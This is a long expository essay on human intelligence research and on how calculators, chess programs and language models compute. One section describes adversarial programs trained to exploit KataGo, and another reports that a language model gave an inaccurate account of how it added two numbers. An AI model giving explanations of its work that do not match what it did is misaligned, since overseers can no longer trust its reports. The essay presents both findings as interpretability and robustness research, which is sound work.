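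*Clocking the Mind* (2006), by the Berkeley educational psychologist Arthur Jensen, offers evidence that recalling arithmetic facts and understanding arithmetic vary separately. Recalling that 7 × 6 = 42 is conceptually much simpler than understanding what multiplication is. Jensen describes pupils in grades 4 to 6 who all got perfect scores on a generously timed written test of basic number facts but differed widely in how quickly they could judge whether a sum such as 2 + 3 = 5 was right. According to Jensen, some bright pupils grasp the principles of mathematics easily but get stuck on longer problems because they have to work out facts that others remember.

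The abilities are still related, though. Pupils who retrieved number facts faster also tended to score higher on Raven's matrices, a common test of fluid reasoning in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. Retrieval speed was also related to more advanced arithmetic, even after allowing for g. Jensen admits that only a long training experiment, not correlations like these, could show whether practising number facts would improve later mathematics.

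*Professional mathematicians differ from controls in their spatial-numerical associations* compares adult mathematicians with engineers and a control group. The mathematicians averaged 30.9 on an advanced version of Raven's matrices, against 26.6 for the engineers and 25.3 for the controls. But in a simple number task, their average response time was 515 milliseconds, against 550 for the engineers and 532 for the controls, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 43 people had scores on the matrices, so the study could have missed a modest difference in speed. It also can't show whether mathematics improves reasoning or good reasoners become mathematicians.

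Fluid reasoning (Gf) seems to have a special relation to g. Sarraf and colleagues cite a large study of several test batteries in which Gf was statistically indistinguishable from g. This doesn't establish that general intelligence is simply the ability to solve new problems, a view close to Chollet's. The individual tests with the highest loadings on g are often tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, which mostly measure what people have already learned.

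Both findings can be true because a test's loading on g is the test's loading on an ability multiplied by that ability's loading on g. Suppose Gf has a loading of 1.0 on g, but any one puzzle has a loading of only 0.65 on Gf. The puzzle's loading on g is then 0.65. If Gc has a loading of only 0.85 on g, but a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.85 on Gc, the vocabulary test's loading on g is 0.72, which is higher than the puzzle's.

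Cattell thought that people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge, which would explain why vocabulary scores correlate so strongly with g. Sarraf and colleagues think the evidence for this is weak. They propose two general factors, one associated mainly with knowledge and the other with fluid reasoning. Their proposal is not established, but the difficulty of explaining the link between vocabulary and g is a good reason not to treat any single test as a direct measure of general intelligence.

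### Four explanations for the same correlations

The simplest explanation of the positive manifold is a common cause, some property of the brain that affects performance on every test. Spearman imagined a kind of mental energy. According to *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, Jensen proposed that how fast people take in information and retrieve it from memory contributes to g.

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a common cause. He suggested that the mind has many small, independent processes and that every test uses some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 such processes, equally important and unrelated, and each test uses 400 picked at random. Two tests will then share about 160, and their correlation will be about 160/400, or 0.4. The first component of ten such tests would account for 46 per cent of the variance, as in the earlier example,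 even though none of the processes is general.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory keeps the idea of overlap but makes it uneven. The theory holds that nearly every test uses executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, whereas verbal or spatial processes help only with tests of their own kind. Executive processes can also act as a bottleneck, so a clerk who loses track halfway through a bill will get it wrong however well she knows her multiplication tables. This would explain why fluid reasoning, which depends heavily on executive processes, is so close to g.

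According to mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues put forward in 2006, abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because they help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary follows more of what the mathematics teacher explains, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. In a version with two abilities, x and y, the levels that a person eventually reaches are

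x = a + m × y and y = b + m × x

where a and b are the person's own resources for each ability and m is the strength of the help. If a and b are unrelated and vary equally among people, the correlation between x and y is 2m/(1 + m²). Help of only m = 0.2 is enough for a correlation of 0.38.

Van der Maas, quoted by Sarraf and colleagues, describes g in mutualism as "an index variable without a causal role". Similarly, a price index is a useful summary of price changes but doesn't cause them.

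All four explanations can produce a correlation of about 0.4, so more test scores from a single occasion won't distinguish between them, but following people over time might. If mutualism is right, children with a good vocabulary at one age should afterwards improve faster at reasoning, or the other way round, and the correlations should strengthen as they grow. With a fixed common cause, one ability would not need to drive growth in another. Sarraf and colleagues report that in 2004 Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle looked for signs that fluid ability contributes to the growth of crystallised abilities and found none. That counts against Cattell's investment theory and is a problem for any version of mutualism that relies on the same link.

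Training could also help to tell the explanations apart. If training improved a true common cause, scores should rise on every test, especially those with high loadings on g. In Thomson's model, practice would help only with tests that use the practised processes. Mutualism predicts that the gain would spread gradually as the improved ability helped others to develop. Brain injuries could test the explanations in a similar way, by impairing abilities rather than improving them. It's quite possible that all four explanations are partly right. For example, poor nutrition could affect many processes at once while vocabulary and reasoning also helped each other.

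Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, rejected the emphasis on one general ability. His theory of multiple intelligences includes eight, among them linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily intelligence, which he distinguished partly by using evidence from prodigies and brain injuries. Researchers on intelligence testing reply that performance in language, logic, mathematics and spatial tasks correlates positively, so these abilities cannot be independent in the way the theory suggests. This is a good argument about those four, though it doesn't account for prodigies. It is weaker for skill at dancing or understanding one's own feelings, where the dispute is partly about whether to use the word "intelligence".

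### Calculating prodigies

Shakuntala Devi, an Indian stage performer who never went to school, became famous as the "human computer". In 1980 she reportedly multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds. Steven Smith, who wrote a book about mental calculators, called this unbelievable because it was so far beyond earlier records. Jensen tested her in 1988 and published the results in 1990. *Who Was Shakuntala Devi?* (Warne, 2026), published on the website of a company that sells an intelligence test, summarises them.

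Devi took 2 to 10 seconds, and 6 on average, to find each cube root that Jensen timed. One of his problems was the cube root of 61,629,875, which is 395. She found the seventh root of a 33-digit number in 40 seconds.

Such problems are easier than they look for someone who knows enough about numbers. The cube of a whole number ends in 5 only if the number itself does, so the root of 61,629,875 must end in 5. The cube of 390 is 59,319,000 and the cube of 400 is 64,000,000, so the root lies between 390 and 400 and must be 395. Devi may or may not have used this shortcut, but remembered facts like these can replace most of the calculation.

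Jensen also gave Devi simple reaction-time tests. Her times were in the normal range for college students and older adults, which suggests that her skill did not come from fast basic processing. She could repeat unusually long strings of digits, but Jensen attributed that to her familiarity with numbers. Jensen, who spent much of his career defending g, concluded that her skill rested largely on a huge store of facts and procedures in long-term memory, and that the motivation to practice an enormous amount probably mattered more than g.

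Devi's general ability is less clear. Warne notes that Jensen measured her reaction times and memory span but did not give her a full intelligence test. The results therefore show that someone with ordinary reaction times can calculate exceptionally well, but they don't establish that her fluid reasoning was ordinary.

Rüdiger Gamm, a German mental calculator, could work out ninth powers and fifth roots in his head. He was bad at arithmetic at school and took up calculation for fun at about twenty, eventually training for up to four hours a day. Multiplying 68 by 76 the ordinary way takes four multiplications, giving 4,200, 360, 560 and 48, and three additions to reach 5,168. After some practice, Gamm needed about five seconds for such a problem. He answered two-digit squares in just over a second because he had memorised them. He could repeat 11 digits forwards and 12 backwards, against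 7 and 6 for a comparison group, but his memory for letters was normal.

In 2001 Pesenti and colleagues used positron emission tomography to compare brain activity during complex calculation and during recall of memorised arithmetic facts, in Gamm and six non-experts. All seven used a network of visual and spatial areas to calculate, but Gamm also used areas associated with long-term memory for events. Pesenti and colleagues concluded that he could store intermediate results in long-term memory instead of holding them all in working memory. This suggests that he had learned a different method rather than just becoming faster at the usual one, much as the volunteers in Rickard's arithmetic experiment switched from calculating answers to remembering them. But nobody had scanned Gamm before his years of training, so the study can't show whether training caused the difference.

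Hermelin and O'Connor (1990) write that the general intelligence of skilled calculators ranges from severe mental handicap to brilliance. *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition* describes G.M., an 11-time gold medallist in mental calculation, who scored above the 99.9th percentile in fluid reasoning and mental speed. Savants, by contrast, have a striking skill alongside a developmental condition or a low IQ. In earlier studies, Hermelin and O'Connor had found people with below-average IQs who could quickly name the weekday of a given date. These people used regularities in the calendar, although they could not put the rules into words.

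*Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* reports that FC, an autistic man, can add, subtract and multiply numbers of up to four digits at a level "clearly above his verbal level". He explained that he finds it easier to treat numbers as seconds. For example, 1,728 + 2,932 becomes 28 minutes 48 seconds plus 48 minutes 52 seconds, which makes 1 hour 17 minutes 40 seconds, or 4,660. His unusual choice of method shows that not every savant calculates by blindly following a procedure.

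None of these cases contradicts the positive manifold. Suppose that skill at calculation correlates with fluid reasoning at 0.4, and that both follow the usual bell curve. People four standard deviations above average at calculation, who are far rarer than one in 10,000, would on average be only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean at reasoning, equivalent to an IQ of 124. About 4 in 100 of them would reason no better than the average person. We should therefore expect some great calculators to have ordinary reasoning if the correlation is moderate. Individual cases can't show how many there are, especially since researchers tend to study the most surprising ones.

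### Brain injuries

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Injuries provide better evidence, because researchers can see which abilities survive. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain, around the areas that handle language. All three had severe trouble with grammar. Such patients may understand every word in a sentence like "The lion chased the man" without knowing who chased whom.

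Yet the three men could still do basic arithmetic, including problems in which the order of the numbers matters. They could also solve problems with brackets, which have a structure somewhat like grammar. For example, 2 × (3 + 4) is 14, but (2 × 3) + 4 is 10. So an adult brain can do exact calculations after losing most of its grammar. But the men had learned arithmetic decades earlier, with their language intact, so their cases do not show that a child without grammar could learn it.

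One such pattern alone might only mean that grammar is harder than arithmetic, and so more easily damaged. Ruling that out requires the reverse pattern, which neurologists have also described in patients who speak fluently but can no longer do simple sums. People can also lose most of their short-term memory for digits and still be able to calculate. One patient with brain damage could repeat only two digits in a row but could still reliably add two three-digit numbers.

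Fluid reasoning can also be damaged selectively. Earlier comparisons of people with frontal injuries and people with injuries further back had not clearly shown which areas were responsible. In a larger study, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2010) examined 80 patients with injuries to limited parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They focused on regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and the upper back of the brain, that are active when healthy people do fluid-reasoning tests. Damage to these regions predicted a loss of fluid reasoning, but damage elsewhere did not.

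These results from 80 patients are much stronger evidence about people in general than any single case. They also count against the simplest version of Thomson's model, in which the processes behind reasoning could be scattered evenly through the brain. They fit process overlap theory well, because the same regions are active in many demanding tasks, but they would also fit a common cause located in those regions. The injuries show that fluid reasoning depends on a limited network, but they don't show whether that network does one thing or several.

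Learned knowledge often survives brain damage that impairs reasoning. To estimate what a patient's ability was before an injury, psychologists often ask the patient to read aloud words with irregular spellings, such as "yacht", because people usually still know how to pronounce them.

### One brain and many people

Two abilities can correlate because the same influences shaped them during childhood, and still depend on different parts of the adult brain. Similarly, people with long arms tend to have long legs because genes and nutrition affect both, but losing an arm doesn't shorten the legs. Correlations describe how abilities vary between people, while injuries show which parts of a single brain an ability needs.

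Two abilities can be separable even when they share some processes. In the example based on Thomson's theory, suppose that arithmetic and grammar each use 400 of the 1,000 processes and share 160. An injury that destroys the 240 used by grammar but not by arithmetic would ruin a person's grammar and leave their arithmetic intact. Across healthy people, the two abilities would still correlate at 0.4. An injury to the 160 shared processes would harm both, so the location of the damage determines what a patient loses, and the size of the correlation does not.

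## How calculators, game programs and language models reach their answers

Researchers can read a machine's design, or record the activity of any part and switch it off at will, whereas they usually have to wait for an injury to learn which part of a brain an ability depends on. They have found that machines can reach the same answer in very different ways, and that the method affects where a machine will fail.

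### Carrying

The method taught in school for adding 36 and 59 starts with the units. 6 + 9 = 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1. The tens are then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95.

A calculator's circuit carries in the same way, though many circuits use binary digits, which can only be 0 or 1. In binary, 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011. For each column, a small circuit takes the column's two digits and the carry from the column to its right. It writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and it carries 1 if at least two are. Here only the leftmost column produces a carry, and the result is 1011111, which is 95.

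The method is exact because it has so few cases. In decimal, the largest total in any column is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is never more than 1. That leaves 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases for a column. After k columns, the digits written so far, plus the carry times 10^k, equal the sum of the parts of the two numbers already added. For 36 + 59, after one column, that is 5 + 1 × 10 = 6 + 9. Each new column preserves the equality. If all 200 cases are right, the answer is right for every pair of numbers whose sum fits in the machine. The same 200 cases cover all of the about 10^16 pairs of eight-digit numbers. The method fails only when the sum has too many digits for the machine, as when someone adds 1 to 99,999,999 on an eight-digit calculator.

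A machine could instead look up each answer in a table. A table of sums for all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries, and it doesn't include 136 + 59.

### Deep Blue

Chess has far too many possible continuations for a program to work out each one to the end of the game. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, searched a limited number of moves ahead and then estimated how good each resulting position was.

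Suppose Deep Blue can play move A or move B. After A, the opponent's replies lead to positions worth +3 or −1 to Deep Blue, and after B they lead to positions worth +1 or +2. A sensible opponent picks the reply that is worse for Deep Blue, so A is worth −1, B is worth +1, and Deep Blue should play B. If it has already found that B guarantees +1, it can stop examining A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1. Chess programs apply this rule at every level of the search.

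*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a chess computer built around 480 special chess chips. IBM's company history page, also titled *Deep Blue*, gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions a second. The paper reports speeds close to that in quiet positions and about 100 million when there were many forcing moves. The average in the longer searches of the 1997 match was 126 million. At that rate, three minutes of search covers about 23 billion positions, which was enough to examine every line to a depth of about 12 moves, counting both players' moves, and to follow the most forcing lines further.

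Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, each with a value, and scored a position essentially by adding up those values. Some patterns were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. Others concerned the safety of the king, or a rook behind a pawn that might soon move out of its way by capturing something. Such a rook received about half the value it would have had with nothing in front of it, and this refinement was critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

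People created and tuned most of these patterns by hand, with some help from two automatic tools. Four grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions, and the machine also used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to favour moves that strong players had chosen before.

Deep Blue's search was calculation in the strict sense. Its engineers improved it, since the program did not learn from its losses. An earlier version, which evaluated positions using about 6,400 patterns, lost to Kasparov in 1996. The engineers then studied its games, found positions it had evaluated wrongly and redesigned the evaluation before the rematch.

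### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its own way of evaluating positions. It started with the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). For any position, the network gives a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

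Before each move, AlphaZero searches many lines of play from the current position. The search favors moves it has seldom tried and moves to which the network gives a high probability or value. AlphaZero then calculates a second set of probabilities, π, from how often the search visited each move. Because the search has looked ahead, π is usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities. AlphaZero uses π to choose a move, then repeats the process for each side in turn until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.

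Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the network was about the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search, and the third discourages very large weights. Suppose the network gave v = 0.2 in a position from which that player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and raising v to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.25. Suppose the network also gave two moves equal probabilities, but the search made 80 per cent of its visits to one of them. The second term is then 0.69, and would fall to 0.50 if the network also gave that move a probability of 80 per cent.

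The next search starts from these better guesses, so it produces still better games to learn from. Training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each.

In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a champion program with a hand-made evaluation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, gave final figures of 60,000 and roughly 60 million. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero had to run a large neural network for each position, on chips designed for the purpose, so it used more than a thousandth of Stockfish's computing. But the comparison shows that good judgement about which lines to examine can make up for a far smaller search. AlphaZero still looked at tens of thousands of moves per decision, against hundreds for a human grandmaster, according to the same account.

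The same method learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In the final tests AlphaZero won 91.2 per cent of its games against the shogi program Elmo and 61 per cent against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught Go program. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could play all three games, and says that AlphaZero was the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong.

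That is true of the method, but not of any single trained program. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games, but trained a separate copy for each. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. Each copy was a narrow system that could play only its own game, and nothing the chess copy learned helped the shogi copy. The games also have fixed rules, a clear result and a board that both players can see in full, which makes it easy to generate millions of practice games. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AI systems often failed when a task changed even slightly.

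AlphaZero has an advantage over Deep Blue on Chollet's measure because its developers built in much less knowledge of the game, but it loses much of that advantage because it needed so much practice.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Self-play can leave a program with very large weaknesses, even though a program that keeps playing itself might be expected to learn to punish its own mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They studied KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public, which learned by a method much like AlphaZero's. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the second program's moves to update it, so that it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

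The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to be far stronger than any human player, but it lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by leading it into an unusual kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the decisive loss.

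More calculation reduced the problem but did not solve it. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of the games when it searched 10 million positions for each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to exploit the weakness by studying the winning program's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

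KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from such positions. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against the retrained program with a slightly different form of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was the extra practice that KataGo's developer had already added. KataGo's May 2024 version had more than twice as much of this practice as the version that Wang and colleagues beat, but a new attacker still won 56 per cent of games against it, even when KataGo used a large search. The second repair was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns. The final defender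 beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defender, won 81 per cent of its games when the defender used a moderate search. The third repair was a different kind of neural network, which had the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore certain positions. They observe that amateurs easily learn to handle these positions. The retrained programs had learned to answer particular examples without learning the general idea, so small changes in shape that make little difference to people defeated them again.

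KataGo still beats professionals at ordinary Go. A program can therefore have a very high average score and also make mistakes that a beginner would avoid.

### Rules of thumb for arithmetic

Language models add without a built-in adding circuit. A model first divides text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or other symbols. In Llama 3 8B, released by Meta in 2024, every whole number up to at least 999 is a single token, so the model receives 36 as one symbol, without a separate 3 and 6 to line up in columns.

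The tokens pass through a series of layers. In each layer, parts called attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each position. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including 95. If the answer is a single token, the model produces it in one pass, without writing intermediate steps.

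In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, chiefly Llama 3 8B. They used a technique called activation patching to find which parts of a model matter when it calculates an answer. For example, they recorded the model's internal activity on "21 + 17 =" (38), then gave it "226 − 68 =" (158). During the second problem, they replaced the activity of a single part with its recorded activity from the first. If this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, that part was important for the calculation.

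Only a few attention heads mattered, and these mostly copied the numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Blocks of neurons in the middle and later layers did most of the remaining computation. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of every other part of the model with its average over many problems, which removed any information about the particular problem. The heads and blocks left intact still accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, on a measure based on how strongly it favoured the right answer.

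They used the same method on individual neurons and found that about 200 in each layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for correct arithmetic. Many of these responded to simple patterns. One was active in subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded, for instance, when a number was even or fell within a certain range.

In a simplified example of how such clues can combine, one clue places the result of 226 − 68 between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 candidates. A second clue, that the number is even, leaves 16, and a third, that it ends in 8, leaves 158, 168 and 178. One more clue about the size of the answer leaves only 158. In the model itself, each neuron only raises some numbers' scores a little, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer.

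Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. They could assign 91 per cent of the important neurons to types that they had defined. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell further on problems to which that type's rule applied than on other problems. On the problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent. It did not fall to zero, partly because other types of neuron still supported the right answer. In a second test, switching off neurons from the types that applied to a given problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from types that did not apply.

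These tests show that the answer depends on the neuron, which is better evidence than observing that the neuron is active during subtraction. But the researchers chose the categories themselves, so the model may not divide the work the same way. All four models also treat multi-digit numbers as single tokens. A model that receives digits separately might learn something closer to carrying.

The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but together those neurons gave the correct answer less support. A fixed procedure avoids this problem because its 200 cases don't have to outweigh support for other answers.

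### Numbers on dials

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described a more orderly mechanism in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. A calculator would get every sum right, while GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

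They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles. A point that moves around a circle while also moving steadily forward traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. In simplified notation, the representation of a number a is a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where T is how many whole numbers fit on one circle. With one number for size and two for each of the four circles, that makes nine in all.

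The circle with T = 10 is like a clock face with ten marks, 36 degrees apart, and shows only a number's last digit. For 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216 degrees, and adding the 9 is a turn of another 324 degrees. The total of 540 degrees is one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the mark for 5. On the circle with T = 100, the numbers are 3.6 degrees apart, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees. Adding 59 is a turn of another 212.4 degrees, which ends at 342 degrees, the position of 95.

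The circle with 100 marks alone would be enough, at least for sums below 100, if the model could read it perfectly. But its neighbouring marks are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would change the answer. The circle with ten marks gives the last digit much more reliably. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models use circles for accuracy, much as people use decimal digits instead of reading sums off a slide rule.

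To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it an addition problem and replaced its internal representation of the first number with that of a different number. The replacement was either the model's own activity for the new number or their nine-number approximation of it. The model's own activity raised the score of the new sum by 8.34 points, and the approximation raised it by 7.21. Deleting the helix from the activity damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole representation of the number.

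The crucial step is still missing. Kantamneni and Tegmark could show that certain blocks of neurons receive the helices for a and b and that the helix for a + b comes out, but not how the neurons combine them. They expect that the neurons use identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

but could not isolate this calculation. The helix also explained less about some other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5. The helix for the answer had less influence in Llama, the most accurate of the three models, so rotation may be only one of several methods that it uses.

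Nikankin and colleagues say that models have no general algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they have found one for addition. Much of this apparent disagreement may be about how to describe what the models do. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 looks like a rule of thumb when studied alone, but it could also be responding to one mark on the ten-mark circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such circular patterns play a part but argue that they are not the whole mechanism. Even if rotation is a proper algorithm, the models still differ from calculators because they carry it out with enough noise to get between 2 and 23 per cent of two-digit sums wrong.

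Neural networks can learn arithmetic more accurately than this. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network of the same general kind only on six-digit addition. It became accurate, and they worked out the procedure it had learned. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that mostly on subtraction. The larger network learned to add and subtract accurately, using the copied parts for both. General language models may therefore add imperfectly because predicting ordinary text rewards rough arithmetic, rather than because neural networks can't do better.

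### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, reaches its answers. Researchers at the company built a second model that imitates Haiku but replaces its neurons with 30 million "features", which often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features activate which others to sketch how the model reached an answer. They then changed the corresponding activity in Haiku itself to see whether the answer changed as the sketch predicted.

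"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two paths that a language model uses at the same time to add 36 and 59. One is approximate and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model does not carry a 1 from the units to the tens, but it has memorised the sums of single digits, as most people have.

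Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two paths as before. They attribute the mismatch to the model's training. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through a separate process of adjusting weights to predict the right numbers. An accurate description of carrying is therefore poor evidence that a model carries, and so is a correct answer.

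The same part of the model also helps with tasks that don't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Haiku predicted figures in a table of costs, the end times of astronomical observations, and the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal Polymer. Adding the journal's volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

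One component serves many tasks, a kind of generality that neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero had. The chess copy of AlphaZero, for example, shared no learned weights with the Go copy. But before the component can help with a citation, some other part of the model has to detect that the year depends on a sum and identify which numbers to add. This step corresponds to the clerk's decision to multiply in the example of the chairs, and Lindsey and colleagues leave explaining it to future work.

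Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even in these, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The other models in these studies also date from 2024 or earlier, and larger or newer ones may do addition differently.

### Written steps and calculators

A language model uses the same number of layers in each pass, whether the problem is 3 × 4 or the product of two 20-digit numbers. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit multiplications, plus additions, so two-digit numbers need four multiplications and 20-digit numbers need 400. If the numbers are long enough, a single pass has too few layers to do these steps one after another.

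Writing out the steps removes this limit. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it processes next, so each step gets a new pass through all the layers. The text also stores intermediate results. For the 47 chairs at £36, a model can write 282 and 1,410 and then add them, instead of holding both inside a single pass. It can even follow the carrying procedure one column at a time. Each column needs only one of the 200 small sums, so a model whose internal arithmetic is rough but reliable for small numbers can solve much larger problems exactly.

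Reliability then becomes the main difficulty, because one mistake usually spoils the final answer. Suppose that each single-digit multiplication is correct with probability q, that mistakes are independent and that nothing else can go wrong. The probability of a correct product is then q raised to the power n²:

| Accuracy of each step | Two 3-digit numbers | Two 8-digit numbers | Two 20-digit numbers |
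|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 53% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96% |

These figures are calculated examples, not any model's scores, but they show why accuracy can fall sharply as numbers get longer, even when a system follows the right procedure at every length. The same applies to any long procedure, including those for solving puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. A system can do better than the figures in the table if it checks its work, for instance by comparing the result with an estimate, as someone might check that the chairs cost less than £2,000.

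With a calculator, the model doesn't have to do the multiplication itself. It writes a request such as "47 × 36" in a form that the harness recognises. The harness runs the calculation and adds 1,692 to the text before the model continues. For two 20-digit numbers, the model has to copy 40 digits into the request and up to 40 into its answer. If it copies each digit correctly 99.99 per cent of the time, the whole answer is right 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent in the table.

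The calculator cannot correct a badly chosen request, and the model may fail to question an absurd result. When LaCour and colleagues gave students a faulty calculator, many of the students also failed to question absurd results.

A score for long multiplication is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers say what the model was allowed to do. If the model must answer in a single pass, the score measures its internal arithmetic. If it can write out steps, the score also depends on whether it can follow a long procedure without a mistake. With a calculator, the model does little of the arithmetic itself. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models answering in a single pass got 77 to 98 per cent of two-digit additions right. Those figures are weak evidence of how well the same models would do with a calculator, and no evidence about the best models of 2026.

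### Mechanism and reasoning

The bag of heuristics doesn't prove that language models can't reason, since people also mix methods when they do arithmetic and are still considered able to reason. Someone working out 47 × 36 may remember that 7 × 6 = 42, follow a procedure for the rest and estimate the total as a check. Rickard's volunteers stopped working out their practice problems once they remembered the answers, and some of the best human calculators depend on a huge store of memorised facts.

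A calculator has an ideal mechanism for addition, one that is exact and works for every number in its range, but it cannot reason at all. If a clean procedure for arithmetic isn't enough for reasoning, a language model's lack of one is weak evidence that the model can't reason.

Studies of the mechanism are more useful for predicting errors. Carrying works for numbers of any length that fits in memory, whereas rules about particular ranges may fail outside the ranges that were common in training. KataGo's evaluations similarly failed in positions that self-play had seldom produced. A person who has learned to carry can add two 30-digit numbers on paper even if they have never seen numbers that long. A language model may manage this too if it writes out the steps, so the whole system may be able to do more than the model can in a single pass.

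The studies also show why researchers cannot rely on a model's own account of its thinking. Haiku's story about carrying came after the answer and played no part in producing it. Steps that a model writes before its answer can affect the result because they become part of its input, but Lindsey and colleagues found cases in which the written steps did not match the internal ones.

They also found evidence of something closer to reasoning in a problem without numbers. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", features for Texas became active as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So it had found the state first and used that to find the capital, although it also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A calculator can't combine separate facts like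 this. But both facts are common in ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could solve a problem whose parts were new to it.

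## Correlations among the test scores of AI models

Studies of a model's inner workings can show that one component serves several tasks, but they cover only a few tasks at a time. Researchers can cover far more by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, and calculating correlations between the scores, as Spearman did for schoolchildren. These correlations are very strong, but their cause is much less clear.

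### A positive manifold in language models

Ryan Burnell and three colleagues did the first study of this kind in 2023, on 29 language models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that they used 27 tasks, while *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports 34. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. The team summarised the scores with three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension, the largest, correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so the three were far from independent. The three-factor model fitted the scores poorly, as the team expected with so few language models.

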